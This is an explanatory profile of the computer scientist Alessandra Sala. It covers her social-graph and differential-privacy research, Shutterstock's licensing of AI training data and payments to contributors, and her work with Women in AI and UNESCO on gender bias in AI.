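# Alessandra Sala: From Computer Science Research to Shutterstock and UNESCO

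## Who is Alessandra Sala, and what did she research before Shutterstock?

Alessandra Sala is an Italian computer scientist who has worked on large networks, data privacy and artificial intelligence. She is senior director of AI and data science at Shutterstock, which licenses images, video and music. She is also global president of Women in AI, a non-profit network for the participation of women in the field, has co-chaired UNESCO's platform Women4Ethical AI, and chairs AMAS, an international collaboration on standards for authentic media. On 27 August 2026, TIME named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI in *Alessandra Sala* (2026). Shutterstock praised its own director the same day in *Dr. Alessandra Sala Named to the 2026 TIME100 AI List* (2026), citing her "sustained leadership at the intersection of AI, data science, ethics, and global governance", but left out the network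 research with which she began her career.

Sala earned a computer science degree from the University of Salerno in 2004 and stayed for a doctorate under Alberto Negro and Vittorio Scarano. Her thesis professor, who later became dean, steered her towards an exchange period abroad, she told the Irish technology site Silicon Republic in May 2020. She went to ETH Zurich, according to a 2015 profile by Edoardo Segantini in the newspaper Corriere della Sera, which a blogger translated into English (Elefante, in *Alessandra Sala, scientist and manager*). She then spent about five years at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in the group of the computer scientist Ben Zhao, first as a student, then as a postdoc and then as a researcher. She won a Cisco Research Award in 2011. One magazine places her California years in Berkeley, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because the papers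 she published in 2009 and 2011 all give a Santa Barbara address.

### Facebook friendships and actual contact

In computer science, a graph is a set of points (nodes) connected by links (edges). In a social graph, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. A node's degree is its number of edges, so a person with 80 friends has degree 80. By 2008, engineers were building social graphs into spam filters and other defences, assuming that a friend link signals trust. *User Interactions in Social Networks and their Implications* (Wilson, Boe and colleagues, 2009) checked that assumption on Facebook. Sala was the third of its five authors.

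They gathered their data with a crawler, a program that moves from profile to profile by following friend links. At the time, Facebook sorted its users into regional networks that anyone could join, and members of a network could view each other's profiles by default. Between March and May 2008, the group crawled the 22 largest of these networks and collected just over 10 million profiles (56% of the membership), 940 million friend links and 24 million interactions. They counted as an interaction any comment on a photo or post on a friend's Wall, the message board on each profile. To check whether the crawler was missing people, they ran five simultaneous crawls of San Francisco, starting from between 50 and 5,000 profiles. The largest and smallest results differed by 242 users out of about 169,000.

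Most users interacted mainly with a small share of their friends. For about 90% of users, a fifth of their friends accounted for 70% of their interactions, and nearly all users had no recorded contact with at least 40% of their friends. People also added friends more often than they commented. In a daily log of activity in San Francisco in October 2008, new friendships made up about 45% of events and comments only about 10%.

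Wilson and colleagues therefore proposed the interaction graph, which keeps every person in the social graph but only the links between people who interacted through messages or comments. Each link must have a minimum number of interactions within a set period. The loosest version requires one interaction at any point since 2004, and stricter ones require one within a year, six months or two months. The model leaves out who wrote to whom, which is a simplification, since only 65% of users had all their interactions returned.

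The interaction graphs are also less clustered. The clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible friendships among a person's friends that actually exist, averaged about 0.17 in the Facebook social graphs and less than half that in the interaction graphs, where the paths between people were also longer. The paper's conclusion overstates this difference as "an absence of small-world clustering". The body of the paper correctly describes the interaction graphs as small worlds, since their clustering is still far above the coefficient of about 0.000007 calculated for a random graph of the same size.

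The group simulated two systems on both kinds of graph to see whether the difference matters to software. One, Reliable Email, lets messages from friends and friends of friends skip the spam filter. The researchers turned a random few percent of users into spammers and counted how many people received the spam. On the social graph, spam soon reached 90% of users. On the interaction graphs, the figure was 40% lower when there were few spammers and 20% lower when there were many.

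SybilGuard, the other system, is designed to detect a single attacker posing as many people. It traces a random route through the network from each of two users, and one accepts the other as genuine if the routes cross. For 25,000 random pairs on the social graph, nearly all routes crossed once they were 1,200 steps long. On the interaction graphs, many never crossed, partly because they looped back to their starting point. Routes looped back in 3.8% of cases on the social graph and 23.1% on the strictest interaction graph. SybilGuard therefore looked worse on the interaction graphs than on the social graph, while the first system looked better.

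The skew in contact is hard to dispute at this scale, but its implications for trust are less certain. Wall posts and photo comments leave out private messages and offline contact, so close friends may show no interaction in the data. The simulations also lack an obvious control, a friendship graph with links removed at random until the same number remain. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from which links are removed and how much from having fewer links. The group later published a longer journal version, *Beyond social graphs* (Wilson, Sala and colleagues, 2012), with Sala as second author.

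Size was another obstacle, because finding the number of steps between two people could take a minute or more on the biggest networks. *Fast and Scalable Analysis of Massive Social Graphs* (Zhao, Sala and colleagues, 2011) presented Rigel, a system that gives every person a position in a curved space so that the distance between two positions approximates the number of steps between two people. Rigel first positions 100 well-connected "landmark" users, then places everyone else using their known distances to 16 of these landmarks. After this one-time setup, a query takes tens of microseconds, even on a graph of 43 million users from the Chinese network Renren. On the Facebook graph of Los Angeles, the average error was 10% with the curved space, compared with 16% with flat space.

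### Publishing a graph without exposing its links

Research of this kind needs real graphs, but privacy makes them hard to publish. Removing the names is not enough, because someone who knows part of the pattern of links from elsewhere can use it to identify people. In *Sharing Graphs using Differentially Private Graph Models* (2011), Sala, Zhao and colleagues proposed publishing a synthetic graph instead, with a similar structure but different links. They named the method Pygmalion.

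The protection they aimed for is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a published result barely depends on any one link. Take two graphs $G$ and $G'$ that differ in a single edge, and a method $A$ that involves some randomness. The guarantee is that for every set $Y$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(G) \in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(G') \in Y].$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the privacy, with a larger $\varepsilon$ meaning weaker privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1, so the result is almost equally likely with or without the link, and an observer learns almost nothing about it. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is about 2.7.

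Pygmalion first reduces the graph to counts of edges, grouped by the degrees of the nodes they join. One count, for example, is the number of edges between a node of degree 1 and a node of degree 2. Adding a single edge can change these counts substantially. Three nodes in a row form a path with two edges, each joining an end node of degree 1 to the middle node of degree 2. Adding an edge between the end nodes turns the path into a triangle, whose three edges all join nodes of degree 2.

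| Degrees at the two ends of an edge | Edges in the path | Edges in the triangle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A new edge between nodes of degree $d$ and $d'$ moves $d + d'$ existing edges from one count to another. Each move lowers one count by one and raises another by one, and the new edge itself adds one, so the counts change by $2(d + d') + 1$ in total. In the example, $d = d' = 1$, so the total change is five.

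Each count then receives random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. The noise's typical size is the largest change one link can cause, divided by $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, both ends of the new link have the highest degree in the graph, $d_{max}$, and the change is $4d_{max} + 1$. Facebook capped users at 5,000 friends, so for a graph with one user at that limit, the typical noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ would be about 20,000 on every count. There would be some 12.5 million possible pairs of degrees to count, while the largest graph in the study, Los Angeles, has only 7.7 million edges, so the noise would be much larger than nearly all the counts.

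The paper's main idea is to avoid this problem by scaling the noise to degree. Sala and colleagues sort the counts by degree, cut the sorted list into groups, and scale the noise in each group to the highest degree in that group, so counts for people with few friends get little noise. In the simplest version, the count for degrees $d_a$ and $d_b$ gets noise of size $4\max(d_a, d_b)/\varepsilon$. This can be enough because a new link at a node of degree $d$ causes $2d$ changes, all in counts with noise of at least $4d/\varepsilon$. Each change uses at most $\varepsilon/4d$ of the privacy allowance, so the node uses at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the total for both ends, including the new link itself, stays within $\varepsilon$.

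On real graphs, the grouping cut the error by a factor of about ten. Smoothing the noisy counts roughly halved the remaining error. This step does not weaken the privacy protection because it uses only the noisy counts, not the original data. A generator then builds a new graph to match the noisy counts.

Sala and her coauthors tested this on six graphs: four regional Facebook networks, a map of web pages and a map of the networks that make up the internet. (The paper's text gives sizes of up to 1.7 million nodes, but the largest graph in its table has about 604,000.) At $\varepsilon = 5$, the spread of degrees in the synthetic version of the Russian Facebook network stayed within 10% of the original. For the internet map, where a few hubs connect most of the rest, it was off by up to 35%. They also reran the Reliable Email simulation from 2009, and the synthetic graphs came within 10% of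 the true result on the Russian network and within 20% on the web and internet maps.

These are good results for usefulness, but the privacy guarantees are weak. The tests ran from $\varepsilon = 5$ to $\varepsilon = 100$, and the paper treats 5 as strong protection, even though a result can then be up to 148 times as likely with a given link as without it. At $\varepsilon = 100$, the only setting that matched a synthetic graph with no added noise, that factor has 44 digits and the guarantee is meaningless. The paper acknowledges that the generator failed on the larger graphs below $\varepsilon = 1$, where the protection starts to be worth having.

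The proof also contained a mistake. Proserpio, Goldberg and McSherry (2012), in *Calibrating Data to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, reproduced the noise analysis and found it sound, but spotted "a very subtle flaw" in how the method treats empty counts. If no edge in the graph joined a given pair of degrees, Pygmalion released that zero without noise. The published list for the path would therefore have an entry for degrees 1 and 2 but none for 2 and 2, and the list for the triangle would have the reverse, so anyone could tell the two apart however noisy the entries were. Adding noise to the empty counts too would fix this, but Proserpio and colleagues point out that it would make the experimental results less accurate. The accuracy figures above therefore come from a version that does not meet its privacy guarantee. Their own replacement comes with an automatic proof of privacy,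 but it adds two to four times as much noise as in Sala's analysis.

Other researchers took up the method anyway. Wang and Wu (2013), in *Preserving Differential Privacy in Degree-Correlation based Graph Generation*, worked on the same problem two years later. A survey by Li, Purcell and colleagues (2021), *Private Graph Data Release*, covers successors that reduce the noise, for instance by fitting it to the actual graph instead of the worst possible one. *Towards Plausible Graph Anonymization* (2017) calls the method SalaDP and measures how much of its protective noise is left after an attempt to recover the original graph.

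Pygmalion is the earliest method in a table of ways to release private graphs in *SoK* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026). Some later methods handle graphs that change over time or include facts about each person. Some let people add the noise themselves, so they don't have to trust whoever collects the data. Several train neural networks to generate the graph, but these methods allow a small probability that the privacy guarantee fails altogether. A few protect a whole person instead of a single link, which is much harder because removing one person can remove links to everyone else in the graph.

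One problem remains despite these improvements. D'Silva and colleagues explain that differential privacy treats each link as independent of the rest, but friendships are not independent. Once one link connects two circles of people, more tend to follow, so the later links can reveal the first even if the method hides it perfectly. Mistakes like the one in Pygmalion have also made researchers more suspicious of privacy claims, or at least show why they should be. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) presents a framework for measuring how much a generator actually leaks about single links, regardless of the guarantee in its proof.

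### Bell Labs

Sala returned to Europe to join Bell Labs, an industrial research laboratory, at its Dublin site. She told Silicon Republic that she missed the culture and her family, and that the Dublin programme on big data attracted her. The interview dates the move to 2012, while Segantini's profile, in Elefante's translation, gives 2011. The later date is better supported, because Rigel and the Pygmalion paper, published in July and November 2011, both list Sala at Santa Barbara. She may still have started in the last weeks of 2011, since authors sometimes keep an old address on a paper after they move.

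By her own account, Sala was technical manager of a newly formed team within a year and a half, a promotion Segantini dates to 2013. Two years later, according to the same profile, she led 65 people in Dublin who developed communications software and analysed large streams of data as they arrived. The data came from telephone and data networks, and its volume grew after Nokia took over the laboratory. Sala credits the team's success to showing "all the different things you can do with those data sets", but gives no examples in the interview. By 2020 she was head of analytics research, with teams in Dublin and Paris, and had earlier coordinated others in Budapest and Cambridge.

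None of the titles in the publication list *Alessandra Sala*, kept by Webis, mentions telecommunications. Most concern graphs of knowledge, where the nodes are things or concepts instead of users. For example, "What Links Alice and Bob?", which Sala wrote with Jiongqian Liang, Deepak Ajwani, Patrick Nicholson and Srinivasan Parthasarathy for the World Wide Web Conference of 2016, is about heterogeneous networks, graphs that mix several kinds of node and link. On Facebook in 2008, every link was a friendship, and the question was only whether anybody used it. In a heterogeneous network, two people might be connected through an employer, a city or a paper they both wrote, and the task is to find the patterns that connect them and rank them by importance.

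Sala worked regularly with Ajwani and Nicholson, who each appear on six of the listed papers. She was first author on two Santa Barbara papers, in 2010 and 2011, but at Bell Labs she was usually listed last or next to last, as the head of a group often is in computer science. The final paper on the list, from November 2021, is about machine learning rather than graphs of people and concepts. It covers decision trees and how to apply what a model has learned from one task to another.

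## What does she do at Shutterstock?

Sala left Bell Labs for Shutterstock between May 2020, when Silicon Republic interviewed her, and November 2020, when a conference website listed her at Shutterstock. In *Is AI killing stock photography or saving It?*, a late 2025 interview on Computerworld's Today in Tech, she said she joined "five years ago". She told Corcoran (2025), in *In AI, diversity is not just an option, it's a necessity*, that Bell Labs was consolidating into fewer laboratories and that she wanted to stay in Dublin, where she was already working with the Irish government and Women in AI. That article is a friendly profile from the Irish magazine IMAGE, part of a series sponsored by the accounting firm PwC.

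Her first title was director of AI and data science. An author page at FBK, an Italian research foundation, gives this title and links to an article from March 2021. She was senior director by 9 November 2023, when Shutterstock (2023) quoted her in a press release. She was probably promoted between those dates. The festival South by Southwest still listed her as director in 2024, but speaker biographies are often out of date, so the company's release is more reliable.

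### Search, generators and safety checks

Sala leads "the design, the measurement, really the building of AI applications" for customers, as she said in *Ethically Sourced Creativity*, an October 2024 podcast interview with MIT Sloan Management Review. She has also given lectures and tutorials on AI to Shutterstock's staff.

Before image generators took off, this work was mostly on search and recommendations. In its summary of a talk by Sala, World AI Cannes mentions a taxonomy (a scheme of categories) that helps customers search hundreds of millions of images and videos. She told Mobile World Live, a telecoms news site, that the company's recommendation systems now work out what a user wants and adjust the results to their visual taste. Neither account includes measurements like those in her research papers, so it is hard to judge how well the systems work.

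Shutterstock also sells access to several image and video generators under one subscription. Sala told Today in Tech that she had once needed four subscriptions to make a generated video of herself for a presentation. Safety software monitors each prompt, rewrites it to reduce the risk of harmful output, and checks the result before the customer receives it. For customers who want full legal protection, human reviewers also look for copyrighted works, trademarks and landmarks.

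She thinks people who cannot draw or take good photographs, among whom she counts herself, can now make pictures with these tools. Professionals, in her view, can use them to try out ideas before they pay for a photo shoot. She told Mobile World Live that she welcomed the EU AI Act, and in the podcast she wished for AI governance that puts safety first, as aviation's does.

Sala nearly always says "we" when she describes this work, so it is hard to separate her part from the company's. The 2026 release about her TIME award credits her only with having "helped shape" Shutterstock's approach to AI. She told Corcoran that the company let her turn international discussions into a practical ethical framework. This is presumably TRUST, a set of commitments on training, royalties, uplift (wider representation), safeguards and transparency, since she was the executive quoted at its launch in November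 2023. Data licensing has a separate senior vice president, Daniel Mandell, who speaks for it in the company's releases. The record therefore supports a leading role in the AI products and some part in the ethical framework, but does not show that she designed the licensing business or negotiated its contracts.

Her research from these years is harder to trace. The decision-tree paper came out about a year after the move, but it could be work she did at Bell Labs.

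### From upload to training set

Shutterstock describes its training data as rights-cleared, meaning that the owners have licensed it for a stated use, here training AI models. In the podcast, Sala put the library at 825 million items, including images, video, music and 3D models, from 3 million contributors. (A company release a year later gives "2M+" creators.) She contrasted it with the billions of items that other developers scrape from the web without checking them all. Looking at 800 million images for one second each, she said, would take 44 years. It would actually take about 25 years without a break, or 44 at roughly 14 hours a day, but either way it would take decades. Shutterstock could review its collection only because it did so as the work came in, over two decades.

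A contributor uploads a picture with a description and keywords, and reviewers check it for quality and copyright problems. According to Shutterstock's help page for contributors, any work it accepts for the ordinary marketplace also becomes available for AI training, unless the contributor has opted out. Since June 2023 the company has also accepted some work for training alone.

Shutterstock then adds labels, some of them from its own machine learning models. The labels can include where a photograph was taken and the age, gender and race of the people in it, but the company does not share anyone's identity. Staff assemble the items into a set on a theme, such as food or road traffic, to suit the customer. The customer may use the set only to train machine learning models and not, for example, in an advertisement.

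The company launched these datasets in July 2021. In July 2023 Shutterstock (2023) announced a six-year agreement to supply OpenAI with training data. In a March release, Shutterstock (2026) also named the image and video developers Black Forest Labs and Runway among the companies it works with. It offers a research licence for experiments and a commercial one for finished products. Since October 2025, Shutterstock (2025) has also offered to shoot new material to order and to have professional artists rate a model's output, so that developers can train the model towards what the artists prefer.

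### What contributors earn

Shutterstock (2022) announced a Contributor Fund in October 2022, together with an expanded OpenAI partnership. When a developer licenses a dataset, contributors receive on average 20% of the revenue, divided by how much of the set each supplied. Suppose a developer paid $10 million for 100 million images. Contributors would share $2 million, or two cents per image, and a photographer with 2,000 images in the set would get $40. The money arrives periodically as a lump sum. Shutterstock keeps an internal record of which items went into which dataset, but contributors cannot see it in their accounts.

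The stock photographer Robert Kneschke asked 58 others what they had received in May 2023. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports a median of $0.0069 per image and a median portfolio of 2,112 images, so a typical payment was about $15. Kneschke multiplied the median payment per image by the 615 million images then in Shutterstock's library to estimate a total of $4.24 million. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and the calculation assumes that every image earned the same amount. Using the survey's average of $0.0078 instead of the median would give $4.8 million. Shutterstock had not responded to PetaPixel's request to confirm the numbers when the article appeared.

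Shutterstock's revenue gives another estimate of the payments. The company made $104 million from licensing to AI companies in 2023, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock Chief Says AI Needs Photographers to Survive* (2024). A fifth of that is about $21 million, or just over three cents for each of the 615 million images. Kneschke's figure, paid twice a year, would come to 1.4 cents. The gap may only mean that sales grew during the year or that some money reached contributors later. On either estimate, a photographer would need thousands of images to earn $100 a year.

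In the podcast, Sala defended dividing the money by volume against two alternatives. One is to pay only the people whose pictures resemble the generated image, so that photographers of cups earn money when the model generates a cup. She rejects this because a model learns what a cup is partly by learning what everything else is. The other is to pay more for popular pictures, which she thinks would make successful photographers richer and neglect unusual subjects that a model also needs.

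Her first argument shows that many pictures contribute to each result, but not that they contribute equally, as payment by volume assumes. Sam Ransbotham, one of the podcast's hosts, pointed out that someone could flood the library with ugly pictures of cups. Sala agreed that this was "exactly the issue" and said that Shutterstock screens out duplicates and near-duplicates. Bad pictures that differ from one another are harder to catch. She said the company was considering payment rules that would put quality first.

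Volume can be counted, but nobody has a good way to measure what one picture adds to a model. CQUniversity's *Is there a way to pay content creators* says there will probably never be one, and warns that "any compensation isn't the same as fair compensation". Sala admitted that Shutterstock at first put money aside without knowing how to distribute it.

### Consent and competition

Photographers have also objected that Shutterstock did not properly ask them. Contributors can opt out in their account settings, and since August 2024 they have been able to do so separately for images and video. But Shutterstock added the option only in January 2023, eighteen months after the first datasets went on sale, and it covers only future datasets. Before that, the company relied on a clause in its contributor terms that lets it develop new features and products. Whether or not that was legally enough,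 a photographer who uploaded pictures in 2015 could hardly have known that they might be used to train an image generator.

In November 2023 the company reported that only about 1% of contributors had opted out. The rest may be content, but PhotographyTalk asks whether they did not know about the setting or feared retaliation. The figure doesn't show which, because people tend to leave default settings alone. An opt-in system would test consent much better, though it would probably leave Shutterstock with far less to sell.

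The other complaint is that generated images compete with the photographers whose work trained the generator. Shutterstock replies in its contributor FAQ that it pays them for training on their work and again when customers license generated images. In June Shutterstock (2026) added that contributors also earn royalties when a customer edits their work with AI and licenses the result. Sala concedes that each payment for a generated image is very small, but she expects the total to become significant if the tools are used billions of times a day.

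She told Corcoran that Shutterstock built its generative AI with "only licensed content", and TRUST commits the company to holding its AI partners to the same standard. Outsiders would find this difficult to check. In the June release, Shutterstock promises "leading generative AI models" and software that picks one for each prompt, but does not name the models or describe their training data. Shutterstock bans contributors from uploading AI-generated images because it cannot verify which model made them and so cannot ensure that the artists behind the model get paid. Customers could reasonably ask for the same assurance about the models Shutterstock offers. Ben Zhao, Sala's former group leader, has taken a more defensive approach. According to the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, his tools include Glaze, which protects artists against imitation of their style, and Nightshade,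 which makes artworks harmful to models that train on them without consent.

Sala's broader answer to artists is that AI will keep needing them. She told PetaPixel that without fresh photographs, models risk "model collapse", a decline in quality when they learn from generated images instead of real ones. Her usual example is the pandemic. She said in the podcast that before it "we had no images of masks", and that contributors supplied them. This is almost certainly an exaggeration, since surgeons wore masks long before 2020. A generator can also put a familiar object in a new setting, so a new product or a news event would be a stronger example. Her argument shows that developers need new photographs, but not that they need as many photographers as before or will pay enough for anyone to make a living.

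Sala also told Today in Tech that generated and traditional images "reinforce each other", because people who come for the generator then discover the stock library. But in the third quarter of 2026, Shutterstock's paid downloads fell to 90.9 million from 111.7 million a year earlier, and its subscribers fell from 1.06 million to 890,000, according to the company's filing as summarised in secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026). This does not prove that Shutterstock's generator caused the declines, since customers may have left for other companies' generators or for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, the generator has not brought in enough new business to make up for the losses.

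### After the failed merger

In January 2025 Shutterstock and its rival Getty Images announced a $3.7 billion merger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in May 2026 that it could go ahead if Shutterstock sold its editorial business, which supplies news and celebrity pictures. Ray (2026) reports in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger* that Getty's board voted unanimously against this condition. Getty ended the agreement on 7 July. In *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026), the CMA called this "a commercial choice" and pointed out that the companies had earlier offered the sale themselves.

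Shutterstock has remained independent but is in trouble. In August, Shutterstock (2026) set a target of saving $60 million a year, on top of more than $70 million from earlier cuts. On 29 October, Shutterstock (2026) announced the return of its founder, Jon Oringer, as chief executive. He is the third person to run the company this year, counting an interim head. Sala still held her post when TIME named her in August.

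The results also bear on one of her main claims, that paying artists is good business as well as good ethics. She said in the podcast that "there is a much larger return". The 2025 results were consistent with this. Shutterstock (2026) reported record revenue for the year, driven by double-digit growth in the division that includes data licensing. In the third quarter of 2026, however, that division's revenue fell by 76% from a year earlier, to $15.8 million. One bad quarter may exaggerate the decline, because data revenue depends on when the company delivers each order, and the division also sells other services. But contributors receive a share of data sales rather than a fixed fee, so if those sales keep falling, their payments will too.

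## What has she done at Women in AI and UNESCO, and what does she argue about bias?

Outside Shutterstock, Sala is best known for her work with networks for women in AI, although she once considered such networks "a waste of time". She told Silicon Republic in 2020 that male professors and colleagues had always supported her, so she saw no need for the networks. She changed her mind when she learned more about other women's careers and realised how unusual hers had been.

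The existing networks did not satisfy her either. After 15 years of mentoring and role models, she said, the situation in large companies was still "dramatic", meaning dire. She thought sharing experiences would change little unless women then worked on something together.

Her research on networks also affected her view of whom to help. In many networks, the people with the most connections gain the most new ones, which network scientists call "rich get richer". In the simplest model, a newcomer's chance of linking to someone is proportional to the number of links that person already has. Sala realised that she was following the same pattern by giving her free time to people already at the top of their careers. She decided to help those who "didn't even dream" of working in technology.

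The model is a good reason to look beyond the people who already come to events, but it only covers contacts. Someone far from the field may also lack money, schooling or time, and a lack of time was a large part of the problem in Ireland.

### From the Irish chapter to the presidency

Hanan Salam, Caroline Lair and Moojan Asghari founded Women in AI in Paris in 2016 as a small Facebook group. When the group wanted to expand abroad, a contact put it in touch with Sala, who launched the Irish chapter and became its ambassador. She first approached the other technology groups in Ireland so that they would not see hers as a competitor. She thought people already had too many events and messages to choose from, and that another series of meet-ups could make that worse.

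She became global president of Women in AI in June 2021, according to The Org's *Dr. Alessandra Sala*, a profile in an online business directory. That profile is the only source for the month, but she held the post by February 2023, when Silicon Republic's *8 amazing women in AI you need to follow* (2023) listed her as president. The position is voluntary, like the others on Women in AI's *WAI's Global Management Team*.

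The organisation offers education for girls and women, connects its members with AI researchers, and has local teams in many countries. Women in AI also belongs to three EU-supported projects: AI4EU, DIVERSIFAIR and AEQUITAS, which is part of a group of projects on fairness in AI. According to Madrid, in *2025 Year In Review*, its ethics office added four specialists in 2025 and published a series of expert sessions. The subjects included false statements by language models, explicit images, and problems in adapting AI to different languages and cultures.

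The Irish chapter has focused more on training. Its WaiPRACTICE programme gives participants supervised group projects in AI and data science, according to PS Women in Leadership's *About Women in AI Ireland*. Women in AI also worked with Technological University Dublin, the analytics company Krisolis and an Irish training network on a course in the foundations of AI. Sala told The Irish Times that the course was open to everyone "regardless of gender, age and background".

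She also helped launch Ireland's first national master's programme in AI, but found that a two-year part-time degree put off women with jobs and families. So she and her partners created a three-month course, and she told Corcoran that 40% of its students in 2025 were women. That is higher than most estimates of women's share of AI jobs, although men still took most of the places on a course meant to make training easier for women. The percentage does not show how many women enrolled or how many later found work in AI.

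Women in AI's reported reach has grown quickly. Its 2021 event page, *Women in A.I*, lists more than 5,000 members in over 115 countries. The organisation later counted 8,000 members in 140 countries, and the Women Leaders Institute gives 13,000 in 150. Sala put the number of countries at 171 in September 2024.

Even 13,000 members would average fewer than 90 per country, and none of these figures measures how many members take part. Many of the friendships in Sala's own Facebook research involved no recorded contact, and membership of a free online network could easily be just as inactive. The number of people who complete a course or find a job through the organisation would be a much better measure of its work.

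### The UNESCO Recommendation and its women's platform

Sala's work at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is mostly about what governments should do. In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states unanimously adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is not legally binding. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* lists the 11 policy areas in which the Recommendation proposes action, including data, health, education and gender.

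Under the gender chapter, states should include women at every stage of an AI system's life, from research to use. They should also set aside money for this and support women in research, universities and business, according to UNESCO's release in AIwire's *UNESCO Launches Women4Ethical AI Expert Platform* (2023). To help states act on the text, UNESCO provides the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which checks how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation, and the Ethical Impact Assessment, which examines the likely effects of an AI system.

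Women4Ethical AI is a group of experts who help governments and companies with this work. It began with 17 women from universities, civil society, business and regulators, whose task was to share research and collect examples of good practice. One of them was Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. Sala chaired the group with Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences.

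UNESCO introduced the platform in March 2023 at CSW67, that year's session of the UN Commission on the Status of Women, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO spotlights the gender gap in the digital world at CSW67*. The launch release followed in April. GCED Clearinghouse's *Women4Ethical AI Conference* dates the platform to CSW63, held in 2019. This is almost certainly an error, because the Recommendation the platform was created to promote was not adopted until two years later.

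The platform held a conference in Paris on 30 October 2024. UNESCO (2024) listed Sala and Ramos for the opening and closing remarks, and Sala for a panel on AI credentials. Another panel, for which Sala was not listed, discussed how to bring gender into the readiness assessments and how different regions had carried them out. It is unclear whether she has worked on any country's assessment.

The platform also presented a study of AI and gender at the conference. One presenter, Caitlin Corrigan, directs IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. She and other members of the platform examined women's participation in AI, government policy, and cases from healthcare, work, generative AI, surveillance and gender-based violence. They found that most countries had not addressed gender equality in their AI policies, and that those that had were often "only scratching the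 surface", as GCED Clearinghouse put it. The study ends with nine recommendations for carrying out the gender chapter.

UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, published figures in 2025 that support the same conclusion. Of 138 countries, only 24 (17%) mentioned gender in a national AI strategy and 18 (13%) had substantive measures, according to Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* (2026). That is a poor result for a chapter that every UNESCO member had approved. The figures cover only national strategies, and a country's ordinary discrimination law may also apply to AI. But if the Recommendation had changed much, more of these strategies would probably mention gender.

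The UN's training and research institute, UNITAR, still describes her as the platform's co-chair in an undated biography, *Ms. Alessandra Sala*. In August 2026, Shutterstock mentioned only "leadership roles" with the platform, and it is not clear who her co-chair is now. Sala is also a UNITAR trustee and chairs the governance committee of an Irish centre that trains researchers in machine learning.

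According to the same Shutterstock release, Sala has a leadership role in AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a second UNESCO network, which started in February 2024. ITU describes its members as advising governments on request, mainly using the two assessment tools. Sala's tasks there are not public, so it is unclear whether she has advised any governments.

### The Dublin keynote

Sala presented her views on bias in a keynote at the Diversity in Tech Awards in Dublin on 19 September 2024, where she also received the Grace Hopper Award. (In 2021, the Italian association Women&Tech gave her its Tecnovisionarie award for industrial research in AI.) She said that image generators usually show men when a user asks for highly paid jobs and women when the user asks for social workers or housekeepers. She added that they usually depict a "productive person" as a white man and a Muslim as a man with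 a head covering.

According to Business & Finance's *Technology has gender bias, so what does that mean?* (2024), she linked these pictures to the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's work on social tensions. Her examples were men against women and the "first world versus the other world". She argued that AI concentrates these tensions and could "fracture our social structure".

She also spoke about deepfakes, media that AI has made or altered so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. She considers famous victims "not the real problem". She described a journalist from the Middle East, a fellow panellist at the UN, whose parents and children had seen fake content of her with her boss. Sala argued that people without money or standing find it much harder than celebrities to repair their reputations. She does not discuss catastrophic risk or the loss of human control over AI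 in the keynote or her interviews.

### Does the argument hold?

Sala argues that few women build AI, that its data and design reflect this imbalance, and that AI systems therefore serve women worse. She concludes that the teams, the data and the rules all need to change.

Women make up 30% of the global AI workforce, according to International Labour Organization figures that Carmo (2026) reports for UN News in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*. UN Women's *Innovation and Technology* gives a lower share for research, 16%. UNESCO's launch release in 2023 gave 12% for AI researchers and 20% for technical staff at machine learning companies. These figures may count different jobs, so they do not show that the share is rising.

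The reason for the shortage is less certain. Sala blames a lack of trained candidates. At Bell Labs her managers told her to hire more women, but "the problem was that there were none", she told Corcoran. That must be an exaggeration, though a manager filling a few specialised posts might well see no female applicants. Training more women would help with this, but it would do less about those who join a company and then leave. Women in AI itself has published a report on how to keep women in AI jobs.

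A language model can also pick up bias from its training data, because it learns which words tend to appear together. If "executive" appears more often near "he" than near "she", the model will tend to write about male executives unless its developers correct for this. Jayathma Wickramanayake, who leads UN Women's work on digital technologies, told Carmo that models' bias comes from decades of text in which women "were filed under home and family".

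UN Women uses two statistics to show how common the problem is, and both are weaker evidence than they appear. One comes from the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership, which examined 133 AI systems taken from publicly reported cases of bias and found gender bias in 44% and both gender and racial bias in 26%. The 44% is therefore the share of reported cases that involved gender, and is almost no evidence of how many AI systems in general are biased against women.

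The other statistic comes from UNESCO, whose researchers asked language models to complete sentences that began with a person's gender. About 20% of the answers were sexist or misogynistic, and some described women as their husbands' property. This test is more direct, because the researchers gave the models the same kind of task and counted the results. But UNESCO published it in March 2024, and the models it used, such as Meta's Llama 2, are now far out of date. Newer models may well do better on such an obvious test and still favour men in subtler ways, such as when ranking job applications.

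It is harder to show that AI systems serve women worse. A stereotyped picture may offend or reinforce a prejudice, but it is not the same as a wrong diagnosis or an unfair rejection. A better example, from UNESCO's launch release, is medical diagnosis based on evidence collected only from men. A system trained on such evidence could miss an illness whose symptoms differ in women, and its developers might not notice if they checked only its average accuracy.

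UN Women also warns that, outside the AI sector, women are nearly twice as likely as men to hold jobs at high risk of automation. This could hurt many women, but the risk depends on which jobs they hold and has little to do with bias in the models. A model with no gender bias could automate those jobs just as quickly.

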